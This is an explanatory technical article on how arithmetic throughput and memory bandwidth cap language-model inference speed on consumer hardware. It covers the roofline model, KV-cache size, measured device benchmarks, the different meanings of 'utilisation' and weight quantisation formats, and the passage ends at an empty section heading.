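# How compute throughput and memory bandwidth limit AI inference on consumer devices, and how far that compute can be measured

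## Operations, bytes and the two ceilings on a device

A language model is a program that continues text. It consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training and used to predict what comes next. Running the trained model is called inference. Much inference happens in data centres, but smaller models also run on phones, laptops and home graphics cards (GPUs). On these devices, two hardware rates limit speed: how much arithmetic the chip can do per second and how many bytes it can read from memory per second. When one person generates text on one device, the memory rate is usually the limit, and the chip then performs a few percent of the arithmetic that its specification suggests.

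The size of that gap matters to regulators as well as engineers. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for models according to the number of operations used to train them, and United States export controls restrict chips according to their rated performance. Extending such thresholds to inference would require an estimate of the operations a device actually performs, which its rated performance does not reliably indicate.

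### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOPs measure the amount of work, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast it is done. A chip with a peak of 10 TFLOP/s (ten trillion FLOP/s) can do at most ten trillion operations in a second and 36 quadrillion in an hour. Engineers often write "FLOPS" for both the work and the rate, so readers have to tell from context which is meant.

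Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, which repeatedly multiplies a weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. Many chips perform this multiply-accumulate as a single instruction. By convention it counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the operation count is twice the instruction count.

From this follows the rule behind most estimates of inference compute. A token is the unit of text a model handles, a word or a piece of one, and each token passes through each weight once. That makes about two FLOP per parameter per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the fuller version for the transformer, the design that almost all current language models share:

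FLOP per token ≈ 2 × parameters + 2 × layers × context length × model width

Their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, from which the model only looks up one row per token. The second term covers attention, the step in which the model combines the current token with the earlier ones. This step has no weights of its own, and its compute grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the weights account for about 16 billion FLOP per token, and a context of 4,096 tokens adds about 1.1 billion. *CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open-weights coding model, derives the same term and explains that each token attends only to the tokens before it, which halves the work on average. Because the formula uses this average, the last token of a long text costs more than it gives. At ordinary lengths the attention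 term is small enough that most people drop it.

Training takes more arithmetic per token than running the model, because a backward pass follows the forward pass and computes how to adjust each weight. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, for a total of six FLOP per parameter per token. Running a model on a token therefore takes about a third of the arithmetic of training it on that token.

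Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so the two-FLOP rule counts only the parameters that the token uses. The device still needs memory for all the parameters.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

*LLM Inference Performance Engineering*, by Agarwal, Qureshi and colleagues, describes two phases of generation, based on their experience of running models as a service. In prefill, the device processes all the prompt's tokens together. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, appending each new token to the input before starting on the next, because each prediction depends on the previous token.

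Prefill and decoding do the same arithmetic per token but move very different amounts of data. The weights sit in the device's main memory, and the chip has to bring them to its arithmetic units on every pass through the model. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), a blog post by the developer of a small inference program, points out that on-chip caches hold tens of megabytes, while the weights of even a modest model fill several gigabytes. By the time a pass reaches the last layer, later weights have replaced the first layer's in the cache, so the device has to read the whole model again for every token it decodes. Prefill reads the weights too, but a single reading can serve hundreds or thousands of prompt tokens.

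Decode also reads a second store of data. For each token in the text, attention uses two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which do not change once the model has computed them. Inference programs therefore save them in a KV cache. This spares the chip a great deal of repeated arithmetic, at the price of more memory traffic, since every new token requires another reading of the cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for a single sequence:

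KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per value

The first 2 stands for keys and values. Llama 3 8B has 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so at 16 bits per number, each token adds about 131 kilobytes. Patel and Singh calculate 537 megabytes for 4,096 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes for 128,000. The second figure is larger than the model's weights at the same precision.

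### Twenty-five tokens per second

For example, a hypothetical device might have a peak of 10 TFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 100 GB/s, so it can read 100 gigabytes from main memory each second. It runs an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, so the weights take up 4 GB.

Two formulas give the least time a decoded token can take. They appear in Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RooflineBench*, a benchmark for language models on small devices:

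compute time per token = 2 × parameters ÷ peak FLOP/s

memory time per token ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bandwidth

Each token takes 16 billion FLOP, which the hypothetical device can perform in 1.6 milliseconds at its peak of 10 trillion FLOP per second. Reading 4 GB at 100 GB/s takes 40 milliseconds. *How fast can an LLM go?* explains that only the longer of the two times matters, because a chip can calculate and load data at the same time. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives a fuller account that includes the time for sending data between chips, which is zero for a single chip. The device can therefore decode at most 25 tokens per second, which uses 0.4 TFLOP/s, or 4% of its peak.

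If the manufacturer doubles the chip's peak compute to 20 TFLOP/s but leaves memory bandwidth unchanged, decode stays at 25 tokens per second and uses 2% of that peak. Doubling the bandwidth instead raises decode to 50 tokens per second without changing the advertised compute figure.

During prefill, the device can read the weights once for a long prompt, so arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth limits its speed. The ceiling is 10 trillion operations per second divided by 16 billion operations per token, or 625 tokens per second. At that rate, the device could process a 1,000-token prompt in 1.6 seconds, whereas decoding the same number of tokens would take 40 seconds.

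### The roofline

The comparison of times has a more general form, which engineers call the roofline model. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed it for the multicore processors of the time, well before language models of this kind existed. It rests on the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves from main memory. The literature on language models mostly calls this arithmetic intensity. Williams and his co-authors preferred "operational intensity", to make clear that they counted only the traffic that gets past the caches and reaches main memory, and that is the sense which matters here. Their rule is:

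attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the rule is a line that slopes upward and then turns flat, hence the name. A program under the slope is memory-bound, and one under the flat part is compute-bound. The two parts meet at the ridge point, the lowest intensity at which a program could reach the chip's peak compute. This intensity equals peak compute divided by bandwidth.

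For each token, decoding a single sequence performs two operations per parameter and reads each parameter from memory once. The intensity is therefore 2 divided by the bytes per parameter, whatever the size of the model, which gives 1 FLOP per byte at 16 bits and 4 at 4 bits. The invented device has a ridge point of 10 trillion FLOP per second divided by 100 billion bytes per second, or 100 FLOP per byte. At 4 bits, the intensity is 4% of the ridge point, the same percentage as before.

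The formula also shows when prefill shifts from being limited by memory bandwidth to being limited by compute. A prompt of several tokens multiplies the operations but not the bytes of weights read, so the intensity on this device is about 4 operations per byte for each token in the prompt, and 25 tokens are enough to reach the ridge. Serving several users at once similarly raises the intensity of decode, because each read of the weights then produces a token for every user.

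Real devices have lower ridge points than the invented one if the peak is the maker's figure for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Bi and colleagues list five, from about 9 FLOP per byte for a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, to 38 for NVIDIA's RTX 3090 graphics card. Even the lowest of these exceeds the intensity of 4-bit decode. The figures are higher when the peak refers to the specialised matrix units in modern GPUs. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) calculate 214 for the H100 NVL, a data-centre card. Ridge points rise when peak arithmetic grows faster than memory bandwidth, as Williams and colleagues showed with two AMD processors. The four-core Opteron X4 had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic of the two-core X2 but the same memory channels, so the ridge point rose from 1.0 to 4.4. Programs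 with an intensity below 1.0 gained nothing from the extra cores because memory bandwidth already limited them.

All of these are upper bounds. How close a program gets to them depends on the software and the chip, and in the best case it gets very close. *LLM inference speed of light* calculates the limit for Mistral 7B, whose 16-bit weights require reading about 14.2 GB per token. An RTX 4090 with 1,008 GB/s of bandwidth therefore needs at least 14.1 milliseconds per token, and the author's program took 15.4. On the processor cores of an Apple M2 Air, the same program reached only about 65% of the advertised bandwidth. The gap is often larger in data centres. *How fast can an LLM go?* compared its own limits with published benchmark results and found that most configurations reached between 20% and 50% of those limits.

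The simple decode formula also leaves out the KV cache. With a cache shaped like Llama 3 8B's and 4,096 tokens of text, the invented device reads about 4.5 GB per token and slows from 25 tokens per second to 22. At 128,000 tokens, it would read 21 GB per token and produce fewer than five tokens per second, if it had enough memory. The prefill ceiling is less reliable than the decode one. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) reports low compute utilisation in prefill for an 8-billion-parameter model at small batch sizes (few sequences at once) and attributes it to memory and synchronisation delays. Utilisation rose as prompts grew longer, so a laptop may process a short question at well below 625 tokens per second.

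### Two ways to estimate the compute used

Say the owner of the invented device pastes in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and gets 500 back. How many operations did that take?

One method counts operations from the model and its tokens. The exchange had 1,500 tokens at 16 billion FLOP each, for a total of 24 trillion FLOP. This method needs only the parameter count and the number of tokens, so the result would be the same on a phone or in a data centre.

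The other method starts from the hardware and multiplies peak FLOP/s by time and by compute utilisation, the share of peak arithmetic that went into operations needed to run the model. At the ideal speeds, prefill takes 1.6 seconds and decode takes 20. The chip could have done 216 trillion FLOP in those 21.6 seconds, so the correct utilisation is 11%. Someone who did not know that might use a figure from training. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured average compute utilisation of 28% to 44% on six GPUs when training with 128 sequences at a time. Using 40% would give 86 trillion FLOP, more than three times the correct count.

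The 11% average also changes from one conversation to the next. Decode accounts for a third of the operations in this example but 93% of the time, so the average falls as the answer gets longer relative to the prompt. A 100-token prompt with 2,000 tokens of output would bring it down to 4.2%. Reasoning models shift the balance towards output because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

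The two methods can reduce to the same calculation. Enskat and Wiesner define compute utilisation as tokens per second, times FLOP per token, divided by peak FLOP/s. When this utilisation is multiplied by peak FLOP/s and time, the peak cancels and leaves tokens times FLOP per token, which is the first method. The hardware method adds information only when its utilisation figure comes from something other than a token count.

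Compute throughput can be measured with the chip's own counters. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) takes the share of clock cycles in which a GPU's matrix units were active and multiplies it by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum, because a chip that slows down to stay cool does less work per second even if its matrix units are active in every cycle. During decode, however, active matrix units may be doing very little useful work. Siavashi and colleagues found that the H100's matrix instruction for 16-bit numbers always works on blocks of 64 rows. Decoding for one user fills one row, and the hardware processes the rest as padding. They estimate that, for one to eight sequences at a time, a reading of compute throughput overstates the useful matrix arithmetic by a factor of 8 to 64. The block size is specific to that generation of chip, so the factor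 may differ on a laptop, but any counter that measures activity can overstate useful work in the same way.

Bi and colleagues also avoided counters because the instrumentation slows the program and makes the result less accurate. They calculated the operations from each model's architecture and measured only the time. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) would class a figure calculated this way as derived evidence, which comes from applying a formula to measured values and is no more reliable than the weakest of them. Figures like the 25 tokens per second above are analytical in that scheme and are only as reliable as their assumptions.

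The peak compute rate depends on the number format, and data sheets often quote a rate that applies only to matrices with zeros in a fixed pattern, which lets the chip skip half of the multiplications. For the H100 NVL, this rate is 1,671 TFLOP/s, compared with 835 for ordinary dense matrices. Dividing by the larger number halves the calculated compute utilisation, even though the chip's performance is the same.

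### Three meanings of utilisation

People also use "utilisation" for two other quantities. On a memory-bound device, these can be near 100% while compute utilisation is below 10%.

Bandwidth utilisation is the share of peak memory bandwidth used to move the model's own data. Agarwal and colleagues introduced it as "model bandwidth utilisation" because compute utilisation was a poor measure of how well their software handled decode. They divide the combined size of the weights and KV cache by the time per output token, then divide the result by the hardware's peak bandwidth. A 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits that takes 14 milliseconds per token moves 14 GB in that time, or 1 TB/s, which is 50% utilisation on a machine with a peak of 2 TB/s.

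Most monitoring tools display busy time. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), which documents the software interface behind many of those displays, defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of the last sample period in which at least one program was executing on the chip, regardless of how much arithmetic the program did. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a full second. The guide also lists a misleadingly named memory figure, which measures the share of time in which memory was being read or written, not how many bytes moved.

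The table below gives all three for the invented device at its ideal speeds. In the prefill column, memory traffic includes only weight reads.

| Measure | Definition | Decode, one sequence | Prefill, 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute utilisation | operations the model needed ÷ operations possible at peak in the same time | 4% | 100% |
| Bandwidth utilisation | bytes the model needed ÷ bytes possible at peak in the same time | 100% | 2.5% |
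| Busy time | time with any task running ÷ total time | 100% | 100% |

Measurements show the same split, though usually less clearly. When Enskat and Wiesner trained models on one sequence at a time, compute utilisation averaged around 1%, but the reported GPU utilisation was 40% to 55% on the NVIDIA cards and 100% on AMD's MI210. The MI210 figure stayed at 100% at every batch size because its counter only registers whether the chip is active. These figures come from training runs and do not transfer to inference, but the same counters are used for both.

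Decode can also run below both the compute and memory bandwidth limits. *HAWK* (2026), a paper on splitting inference between different kinds of processor, measured a GPU decoding for 32 requests together. Utilisation was 35% for the matrix units and 62% for memory bandwidth during one of the main matrix multiplications, and 22% and 37% during attention. Low compute utilisation therefore doesn't prove that memory bandwidth is saturated, because delays in starting tasks and coordinating the parts of the chip also take time.

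Compute use is also hard to infer from power draw. When Enskat and Wiesner ran one sequence instead of 128, compute utilisation fell from tens of percent to roughly 1%, but power fell only to about 60% of its level with 128 sequences. *HAWK* likewise found that a GPU's power draw did not closely follow its computational efficiency between prefill and decode.

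## Five consumer devices measured against their specifications

Unlike the invented device, real devices rarely run at their specified peaks. RooflineBench, by Bi and colleagues, compares manufacturers' specifications with its own measurements for five devices: NVIDIA's RTX 3090 desktop graphics card, the laptop version of its RTX 3070 Ti, Apple's M1 Pro laptop chip, the Jetson Orin Nano Super (a small NVIDIA board for robots and cameras) and the Raspberry Pi 5. It then times small language models on all of them except the RTX 3090.

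All five devices are older than the study. *NVIDIA Ampere Architecture Whitepaper Available Now* (Burnes, 2020) presented the RTX 30 series as new in September 2020, more than five years before the study. Apple released the M1 Pro in 2021, and even the Jetson dates from 2024, so the absolute speeds are a poor guide to how fast a current gaming PC would be.

Timing large matrix multiplications and additions in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, gave each device's peak compute throughput and memory bandwidth. Multiplying large matrices uses each number many times, so the speed depends on the arithmetic units. Adding them takes one operation for every three numbers moved, so the speed depends on memory. For the language models, llama-bench measured tokens per second separately for prefill and decode. It is the timing tool of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal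 computers. The tests combined short and long prompts with short and long outputs.

| Device | Bandwidth, specified / measured (GB/s) | 32-bit peak, specified / measured (TFLOP/s) | 16-bit peak, measured (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 936 / 560 | 35.6 / 24.3 | 66.2 |
| RTX 3070 Ti Laptop | 448 / 217 | 16.6 / 9.5 | 31.8 |
| Apple M1 Pro | 204.8 / 120 | 5.2 / 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 102 / 59 | 2.1 / 1.3 | 9.6 |
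| Raspberry Pi 5 | 17.1 / 4.0 | 0.154 / 0.079 | 0.0015 |

Measured bandwidth is between 48% and 60% of the specification on four devices and 23% on the Raspberry Pi. Measured 32-bit compute is closer to specification, at 51% to 83%. The three NVIDIA devices ran two to seven times faster at 16 bits than at 32, while the Raspberry Pi ran about fifty times slower. The Pi's result is probably due more to PyTorch's software for that format than to the chip.

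### The M1 Pro at 16 bits

The M1 Pro results include Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. It has 1.54 billion parameters, so its weights take up 3.1 GB at 16 bits and each decoded token requires about 3.1 billion FLOP. With a short prompt and a short output, the chip decoded 50 tokens per second. That is 0.15 TFLOP/s, or about 3% of its measured peak of 4.61 TFLOP/s.

Prefill ran at 1,424 tokens per second. How much arithmetic that represents depends on the output layer, the final matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. In this model it holds 0.23 billion parameters. Only the last token of a prompt needs it, because only that token's scores determine the first token of the answer. Leaving the output layer out gives 3.7 TFLOP/s, or 81% of the measured peak, and counting it for every prompt token gives 4.4 TFLOP/s, or 95%. The lower figure is more likely.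 Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model, processed 2,002 prompt tokens per second on the same chip, and counting its output layer every time would put it at 4.9 TFLOP/s, above the measured peak. (That argument is only as good as the measured peak, which has problems of its own.)

At these speeds, a 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer would take 0.7 seconds of prefill and 10 seconds of decode. In that time, the chip would perform a little over 4 trillion of the 49 trillion operations its measured peak allows, so compute utilisation would be 8% to 9%. The invented device's utilisation was 11% for the same exchange.

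Longer texts slow both phases. Prefill fell to 1,273 tokens per second with long prompts, and decode fell to 43 with long outputs, since the KV cache grows with every token. However, decode after a long prompt stayed at 50, although the model should have had a large cache to read. The likely reason is that llama-bench times prompt processing and generation as separate tests, not as one request, as Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems*. If Bi and colleagues ran it that way, each generation test began with an empty cache.

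The decode speeds do not support one of the study's main conclusions, that a long prompt brings decode close to the compute limit. The study calculates performance by dividing the operations by the end-to-end time, so the high performance it reports for long prompts with short outputs probably comes from prefill.

Their conclusion about model depth has a similar weakness. They varied the number of layers in Qwen2.5 from 2 to 64 and found that arithmetic intensity peaked at three to five layers and then declined, which they attribute to growing weight traffic. But an extra layer adds operations and bytes in nearly the same proportion, so intensity should barely change under the simple decode formula, and according to a caption in the paper's own appendix, depth doesn't affect intensity for the same model on the same chip. The operation count is also uncertain, because the paper's formulas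 allow one operation per weight per token for the attention projections, half of what the two-FLOP rule gives. The tokens-per-second figures don't depend on any of this, so they are the most reliable part of the study.

### When a model beats the measured peak

Tokens per second also provide a check on the measured bandwidth. To decode 50 tokens per second, the M1 Pro had to read 3.1 GB fifty times each second. That requires about 154 GB/s even without the KV cache, which is more than the measured "peak" of 120 GB/s.

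Two other models gave nearly the same result on this chip. Llama 3.2 1B decoded 65 tokens per second at 16 bits, which implies a bandwidth of 161 GB/s, and SmolLM2-1.7B decoded 46, which implies 157 GB/s. Because the results are so similar across three models of different sizes, the chip can evidently deliver around 155 to 160 GB/s to llama.cpp, roughly three quarters of the specified 204.8 GB/s.

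The conflict is larger on the Raspberry Pi. It decoded 20 tokens per second with a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model stored at 8 bits, which takes up about 0.53 GB. The implied bandwidth is 10.5 GB/s, more than two and a half times the measured 3.98 GB/s but well below the specified 17.1 GB/s.

One possible cause is that the test undercounts bytes. Adding two matrices means reading both and writing a third. A script that counted only two of the three would report two thirds of the true traffic. Correcting for this would raise the M1 Pro to 180 GB/s and the RTX 3090 to 840 GB/s, both close to 90% of specification. This is a guess, and it would not fully explain the Raspberry Pi's result, which would rise only to 6 GB/s. PyTorch may use that processor's memory inefficiently.

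A measured peak is the best speed that one test program achieved, so it is a lower bound on what the chip can do. If a real workload runs faster, its speed becomes the new lower bound. The manufacturer's figure is still the upper bound, so the bandwidth available on the M1 Pro is between 161 and 204.8 GB/s. NERSC, a supercomputing centre of the US Department of Energy, recommends finding attainable peaks with a toolkit that runs many small test programs under a range of settings, which is a much stronger test than one matrix addition in PyTorch.

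Qiu and colleagues had the same problem with a Mac Studio with Apple's M4 Max chip. Their copy test reached 396.7 GB/s, but they calculated 425.5 GB/s from a model run. They warn that the ratio of the second figure to the first "may exceed one", because a model's file size and a copy test both only approximate the real memory traffic.

The M1 Pro's figures give a bandwidth utilisation of 128%, which is obviously wrong, but smaller errors are harder to notice. The RTX 3070 Ti Laptop decoded the 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 127 tokens per second, which implies a bandwidth of about 208 GB/s. This is 96% of the measured peak of 217 GB/s, so memory looks saturated. But it is 46% of the specified 448 GB/s, in which case better software or a larger model might reach a much higher bandwidth. The study doesn't establish whether memory was saturated.

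Bandwidth matters less for an estimate of operations. The M1 Pro's decode compute utilisation is about 3% whether it is calculated against the measured peak of 4.61 TFLOP/s or the specified 5.2 TFLOP/s. The choice of compute peak makes a much larger difference on NVIDIA's cards.

### Three ridge points for one RTX 3090

The RTX 3090's measured 16-bit peak, 66.2 TFLOP/s, is almost twice the theoretical peak of 35.6 TFLOP/s listed in the study. This is because the listed figure covers only the card's general-purpose arithmetic units and leaves out the tensor cores, NVIDIA's name for the matrix units that do most of the computation in a language model.

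According to NVIDIA's white paper on the chip, the card peaks at 35.6 TFLOP/s without tensor cores, at both 32 and 16 bits. With tensor cores, it peaks at 71 TFLOP/s at 16 bits if it keeps the running totals in 32 bits, and at 142 if it keeps them in 16, which is less precise. These rates are for dense matrices and assume that the card runs at its boost clock of 1,695 MHz. The measured 66.2 TFLOP/s is 93% of 71, so the PyTorch test most likely used the tensor cores with 32-bit totals.

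Public databases add to the confusion. In *RTX 3090 Peak Performance*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user cites a database that lists 35.58 TFLOP/s for both formats and asks how the precision of the running totals affects speed. The reply refers the user to the white paper and explains that the difference in speed arises only in the tensor cores.

The ridge point moves with the choice of peaks:

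| Compute peak | Bandwidth | Ridge point (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| 35.6 TFLOP/s, specified, no tensor cores | 936 GB/s, specified | 38 |
| 66.2 TFLOP/s, measured at 16 bits | 936 GB/s, specified | 71 |
| 66.2 TFLOP/s, measured at 16 bits | 560 GB/s, measured | 118 |

With 16-bit weights, each token in a prompt adds about 1 FLOP per byte. Depending on the row, prefill on this card becomes compute-bound at about 38, 71 or 118 tokens. The middle figure is the most credible. The first leaves out the tensor cores, and the third relies on a bandwidth test whose results real models exceeded on two other devices. The RTX 4090, the 3090's successor, also reached more than 90% of its specified bandwidth in the measurements from *LLM inference speed of light*, so 560 GB/s looks too low for the 3090. Dividing NVIDIA's figure of 71 TFLOP/s by the specified bandwidth gives a ridge point of 76 FLOPs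 per byte, or about 76 tokens, which is close to the middle figure.

Decode for one user is memory-bound in every row, since its intensity at 16 bits is only 1 FLOP per byte. But the reported compute utilisation depends heavily on which peak is used. If the card read weights at its full 936 GB/s, it would perform 0.94 TFLOP/s, which is 2.6% of 35.6 TFLOP/s, 1.3% of 71 and 0.7% of 142. Multiplying a utilisation figure calculated with one peak by a different peak could therefore give an operation count that is wrong by a factor of four, even if the time was measured accurately.

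The study's analysis has this problem as well, because its "real" ridge points come from the measured 32-bit peaks, although the models tested stored their weights in 16 bits or fewer. For the Jetson, this gives a ridge point of about 23, whereas the measured 16-bit peak would give 161. The Jetson processed 1,203 prompt tokens per second with the 8-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B, which requires at least 3.1 TFLOP/s, more than double its supposed ceiling of 1.34 TFLOP/s. The study also ranks models by their distance from the ridge point, a score called Relative Inference Potential, so the rankings depend on the same doubtful peaks.

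### A newer card

Qiu and colleagues tested NVIDIA's RTX 5080, a graphics card released in 2025. Their copy test reached 801 GB/s and their 16-bit matrix multiplication reached 118.8 TFLOP/s, so the ridge point from measured peaks is 148 FLOP per byte. They then ran models in llama-bench, repeating each test five times and pausing for 45 seconds to let the machine settle.

Qwen3.5-9B, stored at 8 bits, decoded 89 tokens per second from an empty cache. Each token requires reading about 8.4 GB of weights, excluding the embedding table, so the card read about 750 GB/s, or 94% of the bandwidth measured in the copy test. It performed 1.4 TFLOP/s, 1.2% of its measured compute peak. The card used a smaller share of its peak compute in decode than the M1 Pro did, even though it ran a larger model and is about 26 times faster at 16-bit arithmetic.

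Prefill reached 6,861 tokens per second, or between 95 and 109 TFLOP/s depending on the output layer. That is 80% to 92% of the 16-bit peak, similar to the M1 Pro's share. The percentages are less certain here because llama.cpp can multiply 8-bit weights with faster 8-bit instructions, which the 16-bit peak doesn't measure.

The comparison between machines is good evidence for the two-ceiling picture. The RTX 5080 had 2.11 times the copy bandwidth of a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max, and it decoded 2.15 times as fast on average over the 14 model files that ran on both. It had 8.52 times the measured compute and was 7.21 times as fast in prefill. The decode ratios for individual files ranged from 1.76 to 3.26, so bandwidth predicts the average ratio well but the ratio for a particular model only roughly.

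Calculated memory traffic can also be wrong. With 16,384 tokens in the context, Qwen3.5-9B decoded 85 tokens per second. The paper's formula gives a KV cache of 2.1 GB at that length. If the card had read the whole cache for every token, its total memory traffic would have been about 900 GB/s, well above the copy test's result and far above its rate with an empty cache. More likely, the program read much less of the cache than the formula assumes. No counter recorded the actual traffic, so the measurements cannot confirm this.

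### Counters and process monitors

A profiler, a program that reads the chip's internal counters, could in principle settle such questions. NERSC documents the procedure for NVIDIA cards. A developer uses the profiler to count the program's operations and its reads from and writes to main memory, then multiplies the total number of reads and writes by 32 bytes. These figures and the run time give the program's arithmetic intensity and FLOP/s.

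Hardware counters have other drawbacks besides the slowdown that led Bi and colleagues to use a formula instead. A chip can record only some of its counters at once, so a profiler may have to run the same work several times to collect them all. The counters are also specific to a chip and a number format. The operation count in NERSC's example covers only 64-bit arithmetic, which language models hardly use. With a formula, Bi and colleagues can apply one standard to an NVIDIA card, an Apple chip and the Raspberry Pi's processor, but it describes only the work the program should have done.

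Even a simpler quantity, the memory a program occupies, can be hard to measure. On the Mac, the Jetson and the Raspberry Pi, the program's physical memory use was sampled through the operating system's list of processes. This did not work for graphics memory on the Windows laptop. Windows manages consumer graphics cards through its own display driver model, and NVIDIA's accounting for each process requires a different driver mode, which those cards lack. NVIDIA's standard monitoring tools therefore often return an empty value for a single process's memory.

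The paper avoids this problem by running the model with no other program using the card and counting all the graphics memory in use as the model's. This works in a laboratory, but on a home computer, where a browser, a game and a language model may share the card, the total does not show how much memory the model is using.

A program's configuration also does not prove where its weights are stored. The RTX 3070 Ti Laptop has 8 GB of graphics memory, and when a model exceeded that, llama.cpp moved part of it to the computer's slower main memory and speed dropped. Qiu and colleagues instructed the same program to put as many layers as possible on the RTX 5080, but they recorded no memory trace, so they could not rule out that Windows had moved some of the data from their largest files to main memory.

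## One model at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight

The M1 Pro decoded Qwen2.5-1.5B at 50 tokens per second with 16-bit weights. Bi and colleagues also ran the model in two of llama.cpp's smaller formats, Q8_0 and Q4_K_M, which use roughly 8 and 4 bits per weight. Decode became faster and prefill became slower:

| Format | Bits per weight | Weights (GB) | Decode (tokens/s) | Implied bandwidth (GB/s) | Prefill (tokens/s) |
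|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16 | 3.08 | 50 | 154 | 1,424 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 1.64 | 63 | 103 | 1,349 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 0.94 | 90 | 85 | 1,199 |

The implied bandwidth is the size of the weights times the decode speed. The sizes of the two smaller versions are estimates, because they are based on the bits per weight of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The FLOP count per token is the same in every row. Decode is faster in the smaller formats because the chip has fewer bytes to read. Prefill gains little from that because arithmetic already limits it, and the chip must also convert the stored weights back into ordinary numbers before multiplying them. This conversion reduces prefill speed by 5% at 8 bits and 16% at 4 bits.

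### How a block of weights becomes small integers

Both formats divide the weights into short blocks and store a shared scale for each block. For example, a block might hold the four weights 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.04. A simple 4-bit format with whole-number codes from −7 to 7 would store them like this:

1. Divide the largest absolute value, 0.70, by 7 to get the scale, 0.1.
2. Divide each weight by the scale and round the result. The codes are 1, −7, 3 and 0.
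3. Store the four codes and the scale.

To reconstruct the weights, the program multiplies each code by the scale and gets 0.1, −0.7, 0.3 and 0. With 8 bits, the codes run from −127 to 127 and the scale is about 0.0055, so the same weights become 0.121, −0.700, 0.331 and 0.039.

The rounding error is at most half the scale, so one unusually large weight makes the whole block less accurate. If the second weight were −2.1, the 4-bit scale would be 0.3, and both 0.12 and 0.04 would round to zero. Short blocks limit this damage but need more scales.

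Q8_0 stores 8-bit weights in blocks of 32, each with a 16-bit scale, which comes to (32 × 8 + 16) ÷ 32 = 8.5 bits per weight. The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists 8.5008 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Q4_K_M has two levels of scales. Its basic block holds 256 weights in eight groups of 32. Each group has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset, and the block has two 16-bit numbers that scale these values. The total is 4.5 bits per weight, which *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) gives as the figure for Q4_K_M. llama.cpp lists 4.89 because Q4_K_M keeps some matrices at higher precision. An 8-billion-parameter model in this format therefore takes up 4.9 GB, compared with 4 GB at exactly 4 bits per weight.

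### Why a third of the bytes gives 1.8 times the speed

The Q4_K_M weights are 31% the size of the 16-bit weights. If the M1 Pro had kept reading at 154 GB/s, it would have decoded about 164 tokens per second instead of 90.

Part of the gap comes from work that doesn't shrink with the weights, such as starting each of the many small tasks needed to generate a token. This fixed time becomes a larger share of the total as the time spent reading weights falls. That probably explains why Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model on this chip, sped up only from 102 to 105 tokens per second between 16 and 8 bits.

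Fixed time can't be the whole explanation for Qwen2.5-1.5B, however. A token took 20.0 milliseconds at 16 bits and 15.9 at 8 bits, saving 4.1 milliseconds. The 8-bit version reads 1.44 GB less per token, which should save at least 7.0 milliseconds even at the chip's full specified bandwidth, so something in the 8-bit run added at least about 3 milliseconds. Going from 8 to 4 bits cut reading by another 0.70 GB and saved 4.8 milliseconds, about as much as expected from the reduced reading.

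Most of the decode loss occurs between 16 and 8 bits, whereas most of the prefill loss occurs between 8 and 4. Unpacking alone doesn't explain this, because Q4_K_M is harder to unpack than Q8_0, so both phases should lose more at 4 bits. llama.cpp's decode routine for Q8_0 may have been poorly tuned for this chip. Llama 3.2 1B and SmolLM2-1.7B showed a milder version of the same pattern and were about twice as fast at 4 bits as at 16.

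Larger models lose less bandwidth when quantized. In llama.cpp's own table, Llama 3.1 8B decodes 29 tokens per second at 16 bits, 51 in Q8_0 and 72 in Q4_K_M, which is about 2.5 times the 16-bit speed. The implied bandwidth falls from 469 GB/s at 16 bits to 435 GB/s in Q8_0 and 354 GB/s in Q4_K_M.

The speed gains can disappear below 4 bits. The IQ1_M format in the same table uses 2.15 bits per weight, less than half as many as Q4_K_M, and decodes at 73 tokens per second. *Llamas on the Web* (2026), which tested llama.cpp in web browsers, found that decode on its mid-range group of devices was 17% slower with a 2-bit format than with Q4_K_M. Median prefill on those devices fell from 152 tokens per second at 16 bits to 79 in Q4_K_M. The paper concludes that quantisation in the browser mainly saves memory and does little for speed.

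### Small weights with 16-bit arithmetic

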